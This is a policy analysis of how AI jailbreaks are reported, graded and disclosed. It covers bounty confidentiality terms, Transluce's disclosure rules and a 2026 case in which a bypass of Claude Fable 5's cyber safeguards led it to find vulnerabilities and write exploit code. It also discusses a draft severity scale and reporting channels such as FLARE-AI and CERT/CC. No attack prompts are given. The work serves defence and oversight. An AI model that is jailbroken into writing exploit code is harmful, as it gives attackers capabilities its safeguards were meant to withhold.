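A working jailbreak is dangerous until the provider fixes it, because anyone who sees it on social media can try it the same day, usually without technical skill. Some secrecy is still needed after the fix, because a harmful answer about a pathogen remains harmful and because Anthropic could not reuse its test questions if participants published them.

These are good reasons to keep prompts and answers secret, but they don't explain why, a year after the fix, a finder still can't say the jailbreak existed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the current agreements do more for the companies' reputations than for public safety. They propose letting finders describe their work in general terms once the provider has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed, while keeping full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. They also want finders to be allowed to tell governments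 and other affected developers. Their proposal resembles the embargo in ordinary software disclosure, which also lets finders tell affected parties privately.

Their proposal would address most of the reasons for confidentiality, but not all. Some jailbreaks have no complete fix, and if a technique is simple, someone may be able to reproduce it from a general description. A provider could reasonably ask for more time in such cases, but it would be harder to justify keeping the flaw from a government or another company with the same weakness.

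Strict terms also put finders off. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". When OpenAI announced its biology bounty, commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that participants would have no recourse if the company rejected their submissions. One said the work matched their interests but signing was "a lot to ask". A few forum comments are weak evidence of how many finders stay away, and companies have no good way to count those who do.

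Anthropic has already loosened confidentiality terms in another programme, Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model so that they can find security flaws in software. In May 2026 Anthropic let them share findings with other companies, regulators, the media and the public, subject to responsible-disclosure norms, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). The partners had asked for confidentiality at the outset, partly because they feared that attackers would target them. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* quotes the US congressman Josh Gottheimer: "No entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. Glasswing shows that the exceptions are workable, but most of its findings concern other people's software, and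 Anthropic has more to lose when a finding exposes a flaw in its own model.

### Whether fear of liability rewards silence

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies may stay silent to avoid creating a record that could hurt them in court. A company that ignores unsolicited reports and accepts the rest under non-disclosure agreements leaves less for a court or the public to find. As evidence that companies worry about liability, their essay cites OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI retreated from its support after a public backlash.

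OpenAI's testimony shows that it cares about liability, as any large company would, but not that it ignores reports for that reason. It pays for jailbreaks and keeps records of them. Ignoring a report is also a poor legal defence, because the finder still has a dated copy of the email, and a jury might judge a company that ignored a warning more harshly than one that tried to fix the problem and failed. The incentive to avoid reports is probably strongest at companies without a reporting channel, since opening one would bring a steady supply of warnings that they would have to act on. A legal duty to record and answer reports would remove that incentive.

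### An evaluator's own rules

Finders can also set their own disclosure terms. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, did so in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026), published partly to meet a requirement of AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators. The policy treats a flaw as a security vulnerability if it is reproducible, is widely agreed to be undesirable, could help malicious actors cause concrete harm soon, and has a feasible technical fix. This category includes universal jailbreaks and the most serious weaknesses in biology and cyber safeguards. Transluce generally warns the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers whose models could have the same flaw.

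Transluce publishes more freely about what it calls behavioural flaws, such as flattery, manipulation or poor handling of a user's mental health crisis. It decides case by case whether to warn the developer first, based on whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help the public. It makes sense to treat these flaws differently from jailbreaks, which help attackers when published. News that a chatbot encourages delusions mostly helps people choose a safer product.

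The distinction is less clear for a universal jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix. Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but this one would not meet its requirement that a fix be feasible. A separate exception lets Transluce withhold details if publishing them would do more harm than good, so it could announce that the jailbreak exists without explaining how it works.

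Transluce may give no advance notice to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that have a pattern of retaliating against researchers. This gives companies a reason to protect researchers, since they may otherwise learn about a flaw when the public does. When Transluce needs special access to a model, the developer may require a non-disclosure agreement in return. Transluce accepts that such an agreement can override its own disclosure policy, including the 60-day limit.

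## How a jailbreak's severity is judged

Someone has to decide how dangerous a reported jailbreak is. The decision affects how quickly the provider fixes it and, in extreme cases, whether the model stays available. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed so sharply about one jailbreak that Anthropic's newest models went offline for almost three weeks.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

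Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping hackers, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the US government. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that officials had also heard of jailbreaks by researchers at several other companies.

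On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to CNAS, the US government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

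Accounts of what led to the directive differ. CNAS writes that the department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic had seen a demonstration, which it said turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It argued that if the government recalled models over narrow jailbreaks like this one, hardly any company could release a new model. The administration said the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner", which is a reason to believe it worked but does not show how much harm it could do.

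Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work, which its filters block as a precaution.

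This conclusion depends on what Anthropic calls the safety margin. The company sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Someone can therefore get past a filter without reaching anything dangerous, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. It distinguishes minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones.

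Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not very dangerous. They are weaker evidence about the bypass, which might also have worked on harder tasks that only Fable 5 could do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe trying the technique on such tasks.

The exploit code also fits poorly with Anthropic's account. After the suspension, Anthropic published a list of the cyber tasks that Fable 5's filters should block. Finding a vulnerability counts as high-risk only if other widely available models can't easily find it, but exploit development counts as high-risk whatever other models can do. Anthropic could point out that defenders often write small demonstrations to prove that a vulnerability is real, but the list has no exception for such demonstrations.

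Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Fable's return and fallout* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

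CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, reviewed the safeguards before the US lifted the controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The security newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says CAISI also verified the 99% figure, which Anthropic does not claim. Lutnick said publicly that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

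If CAISI did think the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, it is hard to see why one bypass justified an emergency order. Officials may have had worse evidence from the other companies, or acted before CAISI finished testing. None of these statements shows how severe the government thought the jailbreak was, so outsiders can't tell whether it overreacted.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

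Similar disputes are likely because providers can't prevent every jailbreak. Resilient Cyber reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Providers therefore need a way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments need a way to decide when to intervene.

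Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale resembles CVSS, the scoring system for software vulnerabilities. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

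A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
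| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

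The reviewer scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the reviewer records the jailbreak as CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. Otherwise, the reviewer adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. The reviewer may raise that level if the scores seem to understate the danger, but may not lower it.

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, and ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. If a jailbreak takes weeks of clever prompting but produces attacks that even experts would struggle to write, it would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation. Unreliable output reduces capability gain because the attacker may still need an expert, for example to tell which two of twenty supposed vulnerabilities are real.

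Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability, made public in December 2021, in a logging component that a huge number of programs use. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell at different times. The model does essentially the same thing each time, but the tools available to everyone else change. Two versions of the example are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model can find the vulnerability. The jailbreak rates as more severe in these versions because it gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere. In the present-day version, every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero, and the reviewer stops there and records CJS-0.

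The example also helps explain why reviewers need to be able to raise a level. Suppose that in 2021 the technique had worked only on Log4Shell and a trusted finder had kept it secret. It would have scored zero for both breadth and discoverability, even though the vulnerability it revealed could have let attackers into a vast number of computers. Anthropic lets reviewers raise the level when the model has found a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software. They can also raise it for other reasons, such as when a jailbreak will take a long time to fix or becomes much more dangerous in combination with other known ones.

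A jailbreak scores lower on the discoverability axis if its finder reports it privately than if they post it on social media. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, since more people can use a public technique. But if providers respond faster to higher scores, finders who report privately may wait longest for a fix. The draft is also unclear about how to score the discoverability of a simple trick that a trusted finder reports privately. Such a trick fits both the description for full marks, a technique that anyone might stumble on, and the description for zero, a technique that a trusted finder keeps confidential.

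Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how it responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as those attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying temporary defences as soon as it confirms the severity. It has not published deadlines for the lower levels, so a finder who learns that a jailbreak is rated CJS-2 still doesn't know when to expect a fix.

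### Measuring danger against other models

By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak in Amazon's report would score at or near zero for capability gain, because weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic had already made this argument in its statement on 12 June, and the scale turns it into a rule. Anthropic had an obvious interest in such a rule, since its main product had just been taken offline. The rule may still be right, but it needs careful testing.

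There is a good case for judging a jailbreak's severity by comparing it with existing tools. If it gives attackers only what a free scanner already provides, blocking it protects hardly anyone and makes the model less useful to defenders. A fixed standard would also go out of date quickly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that today's advanced capability may become common defensive practice. For example, a scale that still rated the discovery of Log4Shell as critical in 2026 would be useless for setting priorities.

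The drawback is that a jailbreak's score then depends on products that the provider doesn't control. If two companies' models were equally good at hacking and equally easy to jailbreak, each company could point to the other's model and say that a jailbreak of its own adds nothing, so both jailbreaks would get CJS-0. Yet the public would be safer if both companies fixed their models.

Counting only what rival models can do without a jailbreak would largely solve this problem. Anthropic made that kind of comparison in June, when it said other public models could find the vulnerabilities without any bypass. But the draft scale refers more loosely to "comparable publicly deployed resources", which could include a rival's jailbroken model.

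The difference matters because some safeguards are much weaker than others. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Adam Gleave runs, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that an attacker could break the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's tests. If reviewers counted jailbroken rivals as existing tools, the weakest safeguards in the industry would lower the severity scores for jailbreaks of other models.

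A jailbreak's score can also fall without anyone fixing it. A jailbreak rated CJS-3 in January might be rated CJS-0 by December because competitors have released stronger models. The provider would then seem safer, even though attackers would have more tools than before. Providers could avoid this false impression by dating each score and keeping the original score in any statistics they publish.

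The riskiest step in using the scale is stopping at CJS-0, because the finder may not have shown the worst that the jailbreak can do. A finder who applied Anthropic's limit on exploiting security holes might demonstrate a jailbreak only on easy, well-known software flaws. A reviewer who judged the jailbreak by those results would record CJS-0 without considering whether it worked on harder targets. The same question is the main gap in Anthropic's evidence about the Amazon report.

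CNAS proposes a process that would help close this gap. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would reproduce a reported jailbreak, try variations of it and test it on models from across the industry before judging its severity. They would consider four things:

- **Universality:** whether it works for one prompt, for many prompts in one field or across several fields.
- **Depth:** whether it works for a single question, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out as an agent.
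- **Unlocks:** how dangerous the resulting content is, including whether people could already get it elsewhere.
- **Diffusion:** how many people can obtain or reproduce it.

Under this proposal, existing tools still affect the assessment, but CNAS does not suggest that a low rating for "unlocks" should end the assessment. Depth is also a useful addition, because a jailbreak that lasts for one answer is less worrying than one that lasts through hours of autonomous hacking, and CJS does not score that difference separately.

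Both scales leave out where a customer is using the model. As Resilient Cyber points out, the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's production systems than in a customer service chatbot. Software security had a similar problem with CVSS, because companies couldn't learn from a severity score alone whether attackers were using a vulnerability or whether their own systems were exposed. CISA has replaced federal repair rules based on CVSS with a decision method called SSVC. A provider can't know every customer's set-up, so customers will have to make part of this judgement themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most of them to skip this step, as happened with CVSS.

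### Harms without a shared scale

CJS covers only hacking. As of August, providers had no shared scale for jailbreaks that help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In their essay that month, Barton-Cooper and Gleave supported CJS and urged other companies to help extend the work to these harms. CJS also doesn't cover fraud, which Anthropic treats as outside the scope of its cyber filters, or chatbots that encourage self-harm or delusions.

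Some organisations have their own scales. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes how the score combines several tests for harms such as illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, and copyright violations. Each test measures how much prohibited content the model produces. This makes scores easier to compare over time, because they don't fall when a rival releases a better model. But the amount of prohibited content is a poor guide to danger if the same instructions are already in chemistry textbooks.

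Extending CJS to biology would take more than renaming its axes. When every scanner can find a software vulnerability, defenders can find it too, and they can usually install a fix. Wide availability therefore reduces both the danger of the vulnerability and the danger a jailbreak adds by revealing it. But if five models instead of one will provide instructions for making a pathogen, more people can get them and nobody is better protected. A zero for capability gain would mean only that the harm was already within reach. A scale for biology should probably rate the danger of the answer separately from how much the jailbreak adds to what people can already get.

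In November the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope* that the system considers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of the CJS axes. Wider industry support would make it easier to compare reports from different companies, but it would not settle who assigns the scores.

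### Who should grade jailbreaks

Providers now grade reports about their own products, mostly with unpublished rubrics. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say one developer may treat a jailbreak as top severity while another barely reacts to it. In Gleave's experience, companies dispute FAR.AI's severity ratings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee they will act.

Letting providers grade severity has practical advantages. They have the logs, so they can check whether anyone has already used a technique. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 partly for this purpose. Providers can also test what a model does without its filters, which helps show how much a bypass might unlock, and they can start on a fix while still assessing the report. An outside reviewer would need access to much of the same material, including dangerous answers that as few people as possible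 should see.

Companies also have a conflict of interest when they judge severity. They like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. In a paid bounty, the company that decides whether a jailbreak qualifies also pays the reward. These incentives don't prove that any company has deliberately marked down a report, but a finder whose report is rejected has no good way to tell without seeing the rubric.

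CJS limits one form of this bias, since a provider that follows it can't use its own judgement to lower the total. But the provider still chooses the scores that go into the total. It could get almost any jailbreak down to CJS-0 by scoring it as offering no more capability than existing tools, and that score is the hardest for an outsider to check.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want providers to publish rubrics detailed enough for an expert in the field to judge whether a jailbreak counts as high severity. Finders could also appeal to an independent expert. If the provider overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. The provider would keep the final say, but repeatedly overruling experts would damage its reputation.

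A public rubric would take fairly little work to write, and Anthropic has already published a draft for cyber jailbreaks. A rubric for biology needs more care, because a detailed description of a dangerous answer could help someone trying to write one. Providers could publish the general criteria and a few harmless examples while keeping the test questions secret.

An appeal would need more preparation, because the expert would have to see the full jailbreak and the model's answers, and the provider would have to share its evidence about existing tools. Someone other than the provider should choose the expert, or finders will have little reason to trust the result. An appeal also takes time, so the provider should fix a potentially serious jailbreak immediately and argue about the grade afterwards. The appeal would then decide only the finder's reward and the public record.

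Others want an outside body to control the scale. The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it grades will lack credibility, and suggests OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used software security guidance, as a better owner. OWASP is already developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities that covers more than jailbreaks. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, so the recommendation is not neutral. The other founding members include people from NIST, the NSA, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, so AIVSS is less dependent on AI companies than CJS but not fully independent of them.

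Government graders, as CNAS proposes, would have no product to protect and could see classified intelligence about attackers. But they would work for the same government that can take a model off the market, and the Fable 5 directive shows that it may explain little when it does so. If CAISI graded jailbreaks, it would help to publish the grade and the reasons for it, without the dangerous details, before another part of the government decided what to do. In an emergency, officials might have to act first but could still publish the grade afterwards.

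## Passing a report to other providers and the public

If a finder has a universal jailbreak that gets biological weapons advice out of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, all four companies need to know about it, and the public should eventually learn that it existed. Currently, the finder has to notify the companies and arrange public disclosure alone.

Reporting a flaw to several providers means applying to OpenAI's private bounty, using Anthropic's bounty or web form, pressing Google's feedback button and emailing SpaceXAI. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says that a responsible finder might want to tell a dozen organisations about a flaw, and that filling in their forms could take a day or more.

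A finder who joins OpenAI's bounty before contacting Anthropic might have no right to warn Anthropic, because OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call this legally ambiguous. The finder might avoid the problem by writing to the other three companies before signing, but would know to do that only after studying the terms. Each company would grade the jailbreak by its own rubric and fix it on its own schedule. If OpenAI blocked it in a week and Google took six months, the finder would have no agreed date for publishing and might never hear that Google had acted.

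With a clearing house, the finder would send one report. Staff there would reproduce the jailbreak, give it one grade and notify all four companies on the same day, under a single embargo. They would then publish an advisory that named the affected models and credited the finder but left out the prompts. They could also test models that the finder never tried. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the Carnegie Mellon University institute that houses CERT/CC, says in the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that someone who spots a problem in one model isn't checking whether every other vendor has the same weakness.

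Nobody yet does all of this for jailbreaks across the industry, though several organisations do part of it.

### How FLARE-AI works

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, a common form, to let finders report a flaw once. Its developers released it as an open-source demo on 1 July 2026. Filing a report takes eight steps, and the answers in the first step determine much of what follows.

The finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Anyone who answers yes to the last question gets directions to the proper authorities and can't submit the report through the form. The other two answers determine which of four types the report is: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an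 incident. The jailbreak in the example would be a vulnerability if nobody had used it to cause harm yet.

Next the finder identifies the affected systems and can choose to identify themselves. After that, they see only the questions that fit their type of report. For example, questions about malicious actors appear only when malicious use is plausible. Once they select a model, they also see links to the policies that the flaw may violate. Only six fields are required, but a finder can fill in up to 30.

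FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a file with standard labels, so a recipient's software can extract the model, the severity and the finder's publication plans without anyone retyping them. It can also convert the file into the formats that CERT/CC and other recipients use.

In the last step, the finder downloads the file and chooses who should get it. FLARE-AI preselects the developers of the named models, along with suitable coordinators and databases. It keeps no copy by default, and the finder can choose to send the report personally.

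This leaves the finder in control, and FLARE-AI saves them from writing to each recipient separately. But it doesn't grade the flaw, set a common embargo or check that anyone has fixed anything, and a recipient such as CERT/CC still has to coordinate the response. It also doesn't help someone who has already signed a non-disclosure agreement that forbids sending the report to anyone else.

### What the consultation changed, and who receives reports

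The 49 experts from 32 organisations prompted many small changes to the form. Contact details became optional. "Policy violations" became "potential policy violations", because the original label seemed to imply that the finder had done something wrong. People who can't identify the model can now say so. Academic researchers pointed out that a chatbot's flattery may look minor in one conversation but still be severe across society, so finders now rate harm to individuals and harm to society separately. AI developers asked for the form to include the finder's country, partly because of their duties under the EU's Digital Services Act.

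Some of this advice came from trials in which security researchers used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had found before. Longpre and colleagues then fixed the problems the researchers ran into. The trials are decent evidence that people can fill in the form, but not that filing a report this way gets a flaw fixed faster.

Longpre and colleagues say that several of the organisations they worked with have committed to connect their systems to FLARE-AI. They worked with CERT/CC, MITRE, the AI Incident Database, the OECD, the model-hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others. Advising on a form is a much smaller commitment than answering the reports submitted through it. At the July release, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, and delivery was not fully working. CERT/CC is the recipient with the clearest public commitment,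 since Carnegie Mellon University describes both the connection and what its staff will do with the reports.

No published figures show how many people have used FLARE-AI since July, or whether any provider has fixed a flaw because of it. Zhu and colleagues invited readers to submit a "first test report", which suggests that regular use was still some way off. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, called the tool potentially useful in a press column reposted by traeai, but warned that such schemes can attract a flood of trivial reports and need backing from credible organisations. A connection to CERT/CC helps provide that backing, but may increase the number of trivial reports CERT/CC has to handle.

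### CERT/CC and CVE numbers

CERT/CC receives FLARE-AI reports through VINCE, the platform it uses to coordinate software disclosures. CERT/CC staff and a specialist AI security team at the same institute review each report. If they think disclosure is warranted, they arrange it with the affected developers, vendors and companies that build on the model. CERT/CC accepts reports about any company's systems, allows anonymity and publishes vulnerability notes. It is probably the best neutral option for the finder with four providers to warn.

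If CERT/CC applied its default 45-day disclosure deadline to the jailbreak, the finder would at least have a publication date. But that deadline suits software a vendor can patch. For a jailbreak with no complete fix, CERT/CC would have to wait longer or publish a note that left out the method.

Whether a jailbreak can receive a CVE number isn't settled. McIlvenny says CERT/CC can issue CVE numbers as part of its work on FLARE-AI reports, but doesn't mention jailbreaks. Under the CVE list's definition of a vulnerability, an attack that makes an agent leak a customer's files should qualify, while a jailbreak that only draws out dangerous advice probably would not. FLARE-AI's designers seem to read the rules similarly, since they provide CVE-compatible fields for "traditional security vulnerabilities" and give prompt injection, model extraction and data poisoning as examples.

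Longpre and colleagues count only two CVE entries related to machine learning. The entries they cite date from 2020 and 2023, so the count may be out of date, but someone who finds an ordinary jailbreak probably won't get a CVE number for it.

A CVE number would mainly give a jailbreak a shared name, so that four companies and their customers could be sure they were discussing the same one. It would be less useful than it is for ordinary software, because customers can't install a patch for a model that runs on the provider's servers. A CERT/CC vulnerability note without a CVE number, like the one for the Cylance bypass, could serve much the same purpose.

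AI companies may become more involved in the CVE Program, but mainly because their models find software flaws. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads vulnerability response at CISA, said that AI companies "should be better represented" in the program (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, 2026). She was calling for participation, not announcing a formal appointment. Companies could take part by becoming CVE Numbering Authorities, organisations that may assign CVE numbers. There were 502 of these at the end of March, and an official at the EU's cybersecurity agency named Anthropic as a potential addition. A provider with that authority might assign numbers to jailbreaks of its own models, but it would also help decide which ones qualified.

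The people who run these systems are already busy. Cerkovnik said in August that CISA's team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time, clearly more than a year earlier (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). If jailbreak reports arrived in large numbers, CISA and CERT/CC would need more staff who understand models, or work on software vulnerabilities would be delayed.

### Databases and private exchanges

The AI Incident Database collects incidents, mostly from news reports, and publishes them so that others can look for patterns. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) takes user submissions about security, ethics and performance. A third public collection, AIAAIC, covers incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. According to the survey by Longpre and colleagues, none of the three has a process for coordinating with affected companies, so they are good places to record a jailbreak only after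 providers have fixed it.

The OECD has also drawn up a common framework for incident reports. Some governments, including the Dutch, use it to share information internally, but it had no form for public submissions at the time of the survey.

0DIN's bounty programme comes closer to what the finder needs. It accepts reports about any company's AI system, coordinates with the affected vendors and has a process for publication. But providers have not agreed to use its grades or meet its deadlines.

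Providers can also warn each other. Under an agreement brokered by the Frontier Model Forum, its member companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can exchange jailbreak data and defences. This could solve much of the finder's problem without any new institution, since one report to Anthropic could reach the other two. Anthropic could even pass on a jailbreak that the finder has promised to keep secret, because its bounty terms let it share submissions.

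It is unclear how often the members do this. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, though outsiders would see little evidence of confidential sharing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it. Until they do, a finder can't safely assume that telling one member is enough.

### The US government's clearing house

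The United States now has an official AI clearinghouse, but it deals with software vulnerabilities rather than reports of flaws in AI models. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. PPC Land (2026) lists its tasks as coordinating scans for software vulnerabilities, validating the findings, and prioritizing repairs and the distribution of patches. The government announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, and K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) traces it to section 2(d) of the order.

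The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in vulnerabilities from across industries. It promised to send information about threats and repairs to defenders in government and the private sector, but did not mention a public list. Companies take part voluntarily, and Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs rather than ordering them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes.

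Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but said Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be valuable, but it wouldn't help someone who has found a jailbreak. In the Fable 5 case, the software vulnerabilities that Claude identified for Amazon's researchers would fall within Gold Eagle's remit if they were new, but the bypass that got Claude to identify them would not.

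Carnegie Mellon University suggests that FLARE-AI and CERT/CC could become part of the government's reporting process. For that to help with jailbreaks, officials would have to widen the clearing house's scope to cover faults in models as well as in software.

| Channel | What it accepts | Who sees a report | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | Any flaw or incident in any general-purpose AI system, except child sexual abuse material | Recipients the finder chooses, if they are connected | Nothing, unless a recipient publishes it |
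| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any company's systems | Its staff and the vendors they contact | Vulnerability notes, sometimes with CVE numbers |
| CVE Program | Security vulnerabilities that meet its definition | The authority that assigns the number, then everyone | An entry in the CVE list |
| AI Incident Database, AVID and AIAAIC | Incidents, flaws or both | Their editors, then everyone | An entry in the database |
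| 0DIN | Flaws in any company's AI systems | Its staff and affected vendors | Some findings, after disclosure |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Information from member companies | Member companies | No figures on its use |
| Gold Eagle | Software vulnerabilities | Agencies and companies taking part | No public list announced |

### Proposals for a coordinator

A March 2025 paper by 34 authors proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center as well as a safe harbour. The center would pass reports of AI flaws to everyone in the supply chain who needed them and manage when they were published. Bugcrowd, a bug bounty company that hosts OpenAI's security bounty, called it "a brilliant idea". Bugcrowd could gain from more AI reporting, but it also knows how much work sorting reports takes.

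Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed a more specialised body, a clearing house for jailbreaks, in August 2026. It would accept jailbreaks all year from finders whose identity it had checked, and grade them against a rubric written with input from all the frontier developers. Outside specialists would check whether the most worrying answers were dangerous. The clearing house would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, help the developers share defences, and pay the finder from a fund that all the developers contributed to. After the embargo it would help the finder publish and release statistics on each model.

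A bill in Congress would have the government do part of this. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 18 June. NIST, working with CISA, would set up a voluntary reporting programme, develop common definitions and standards, and maintain a national database of AI flaws, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. The Office of Rep. Deborah Ross describes the programme as a way for developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models. It would help only if developers chose to use it, and outsiders who find flaws would need the same access. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

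Any central collection of working jailbreaks would attract thieves. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally. But a body that grades jailbreaks has to handle them, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want the body they propose to host shared data for use in training filters. It could reduce the risk by storing techniques separately from the dangerous answers they produce, deleting the answers after grading and giving each developer only what it needs. The risk should also be compared with that of current practice, in which a finder may email the same jailbreak to several companies and keep a copy on a laptop.

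Providers may also refuse to take part, which is a harder problem. CERT/CC can put pressure on a software vendor that doesn't respond by publishing the flaw on schedule, but publishing a working jailbreak would let anyone who read it use it. A clearing house could instead announce that a named model had an unfixed jailbreak of a stated severity and withhold the method. That would embarrass the provider and warn its customers at much less risk to the public. A company that didn't mind the embarrassment might still refuse, and only a legal duty would bind it.

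The clearing house also needs funding. If providers pay for it, its staff may hesitate to give a large contributor's model a bad grade. A fixed levy would be safer than voluntary donations, because a company couldn't withdraw its money after an unwelcome decision.

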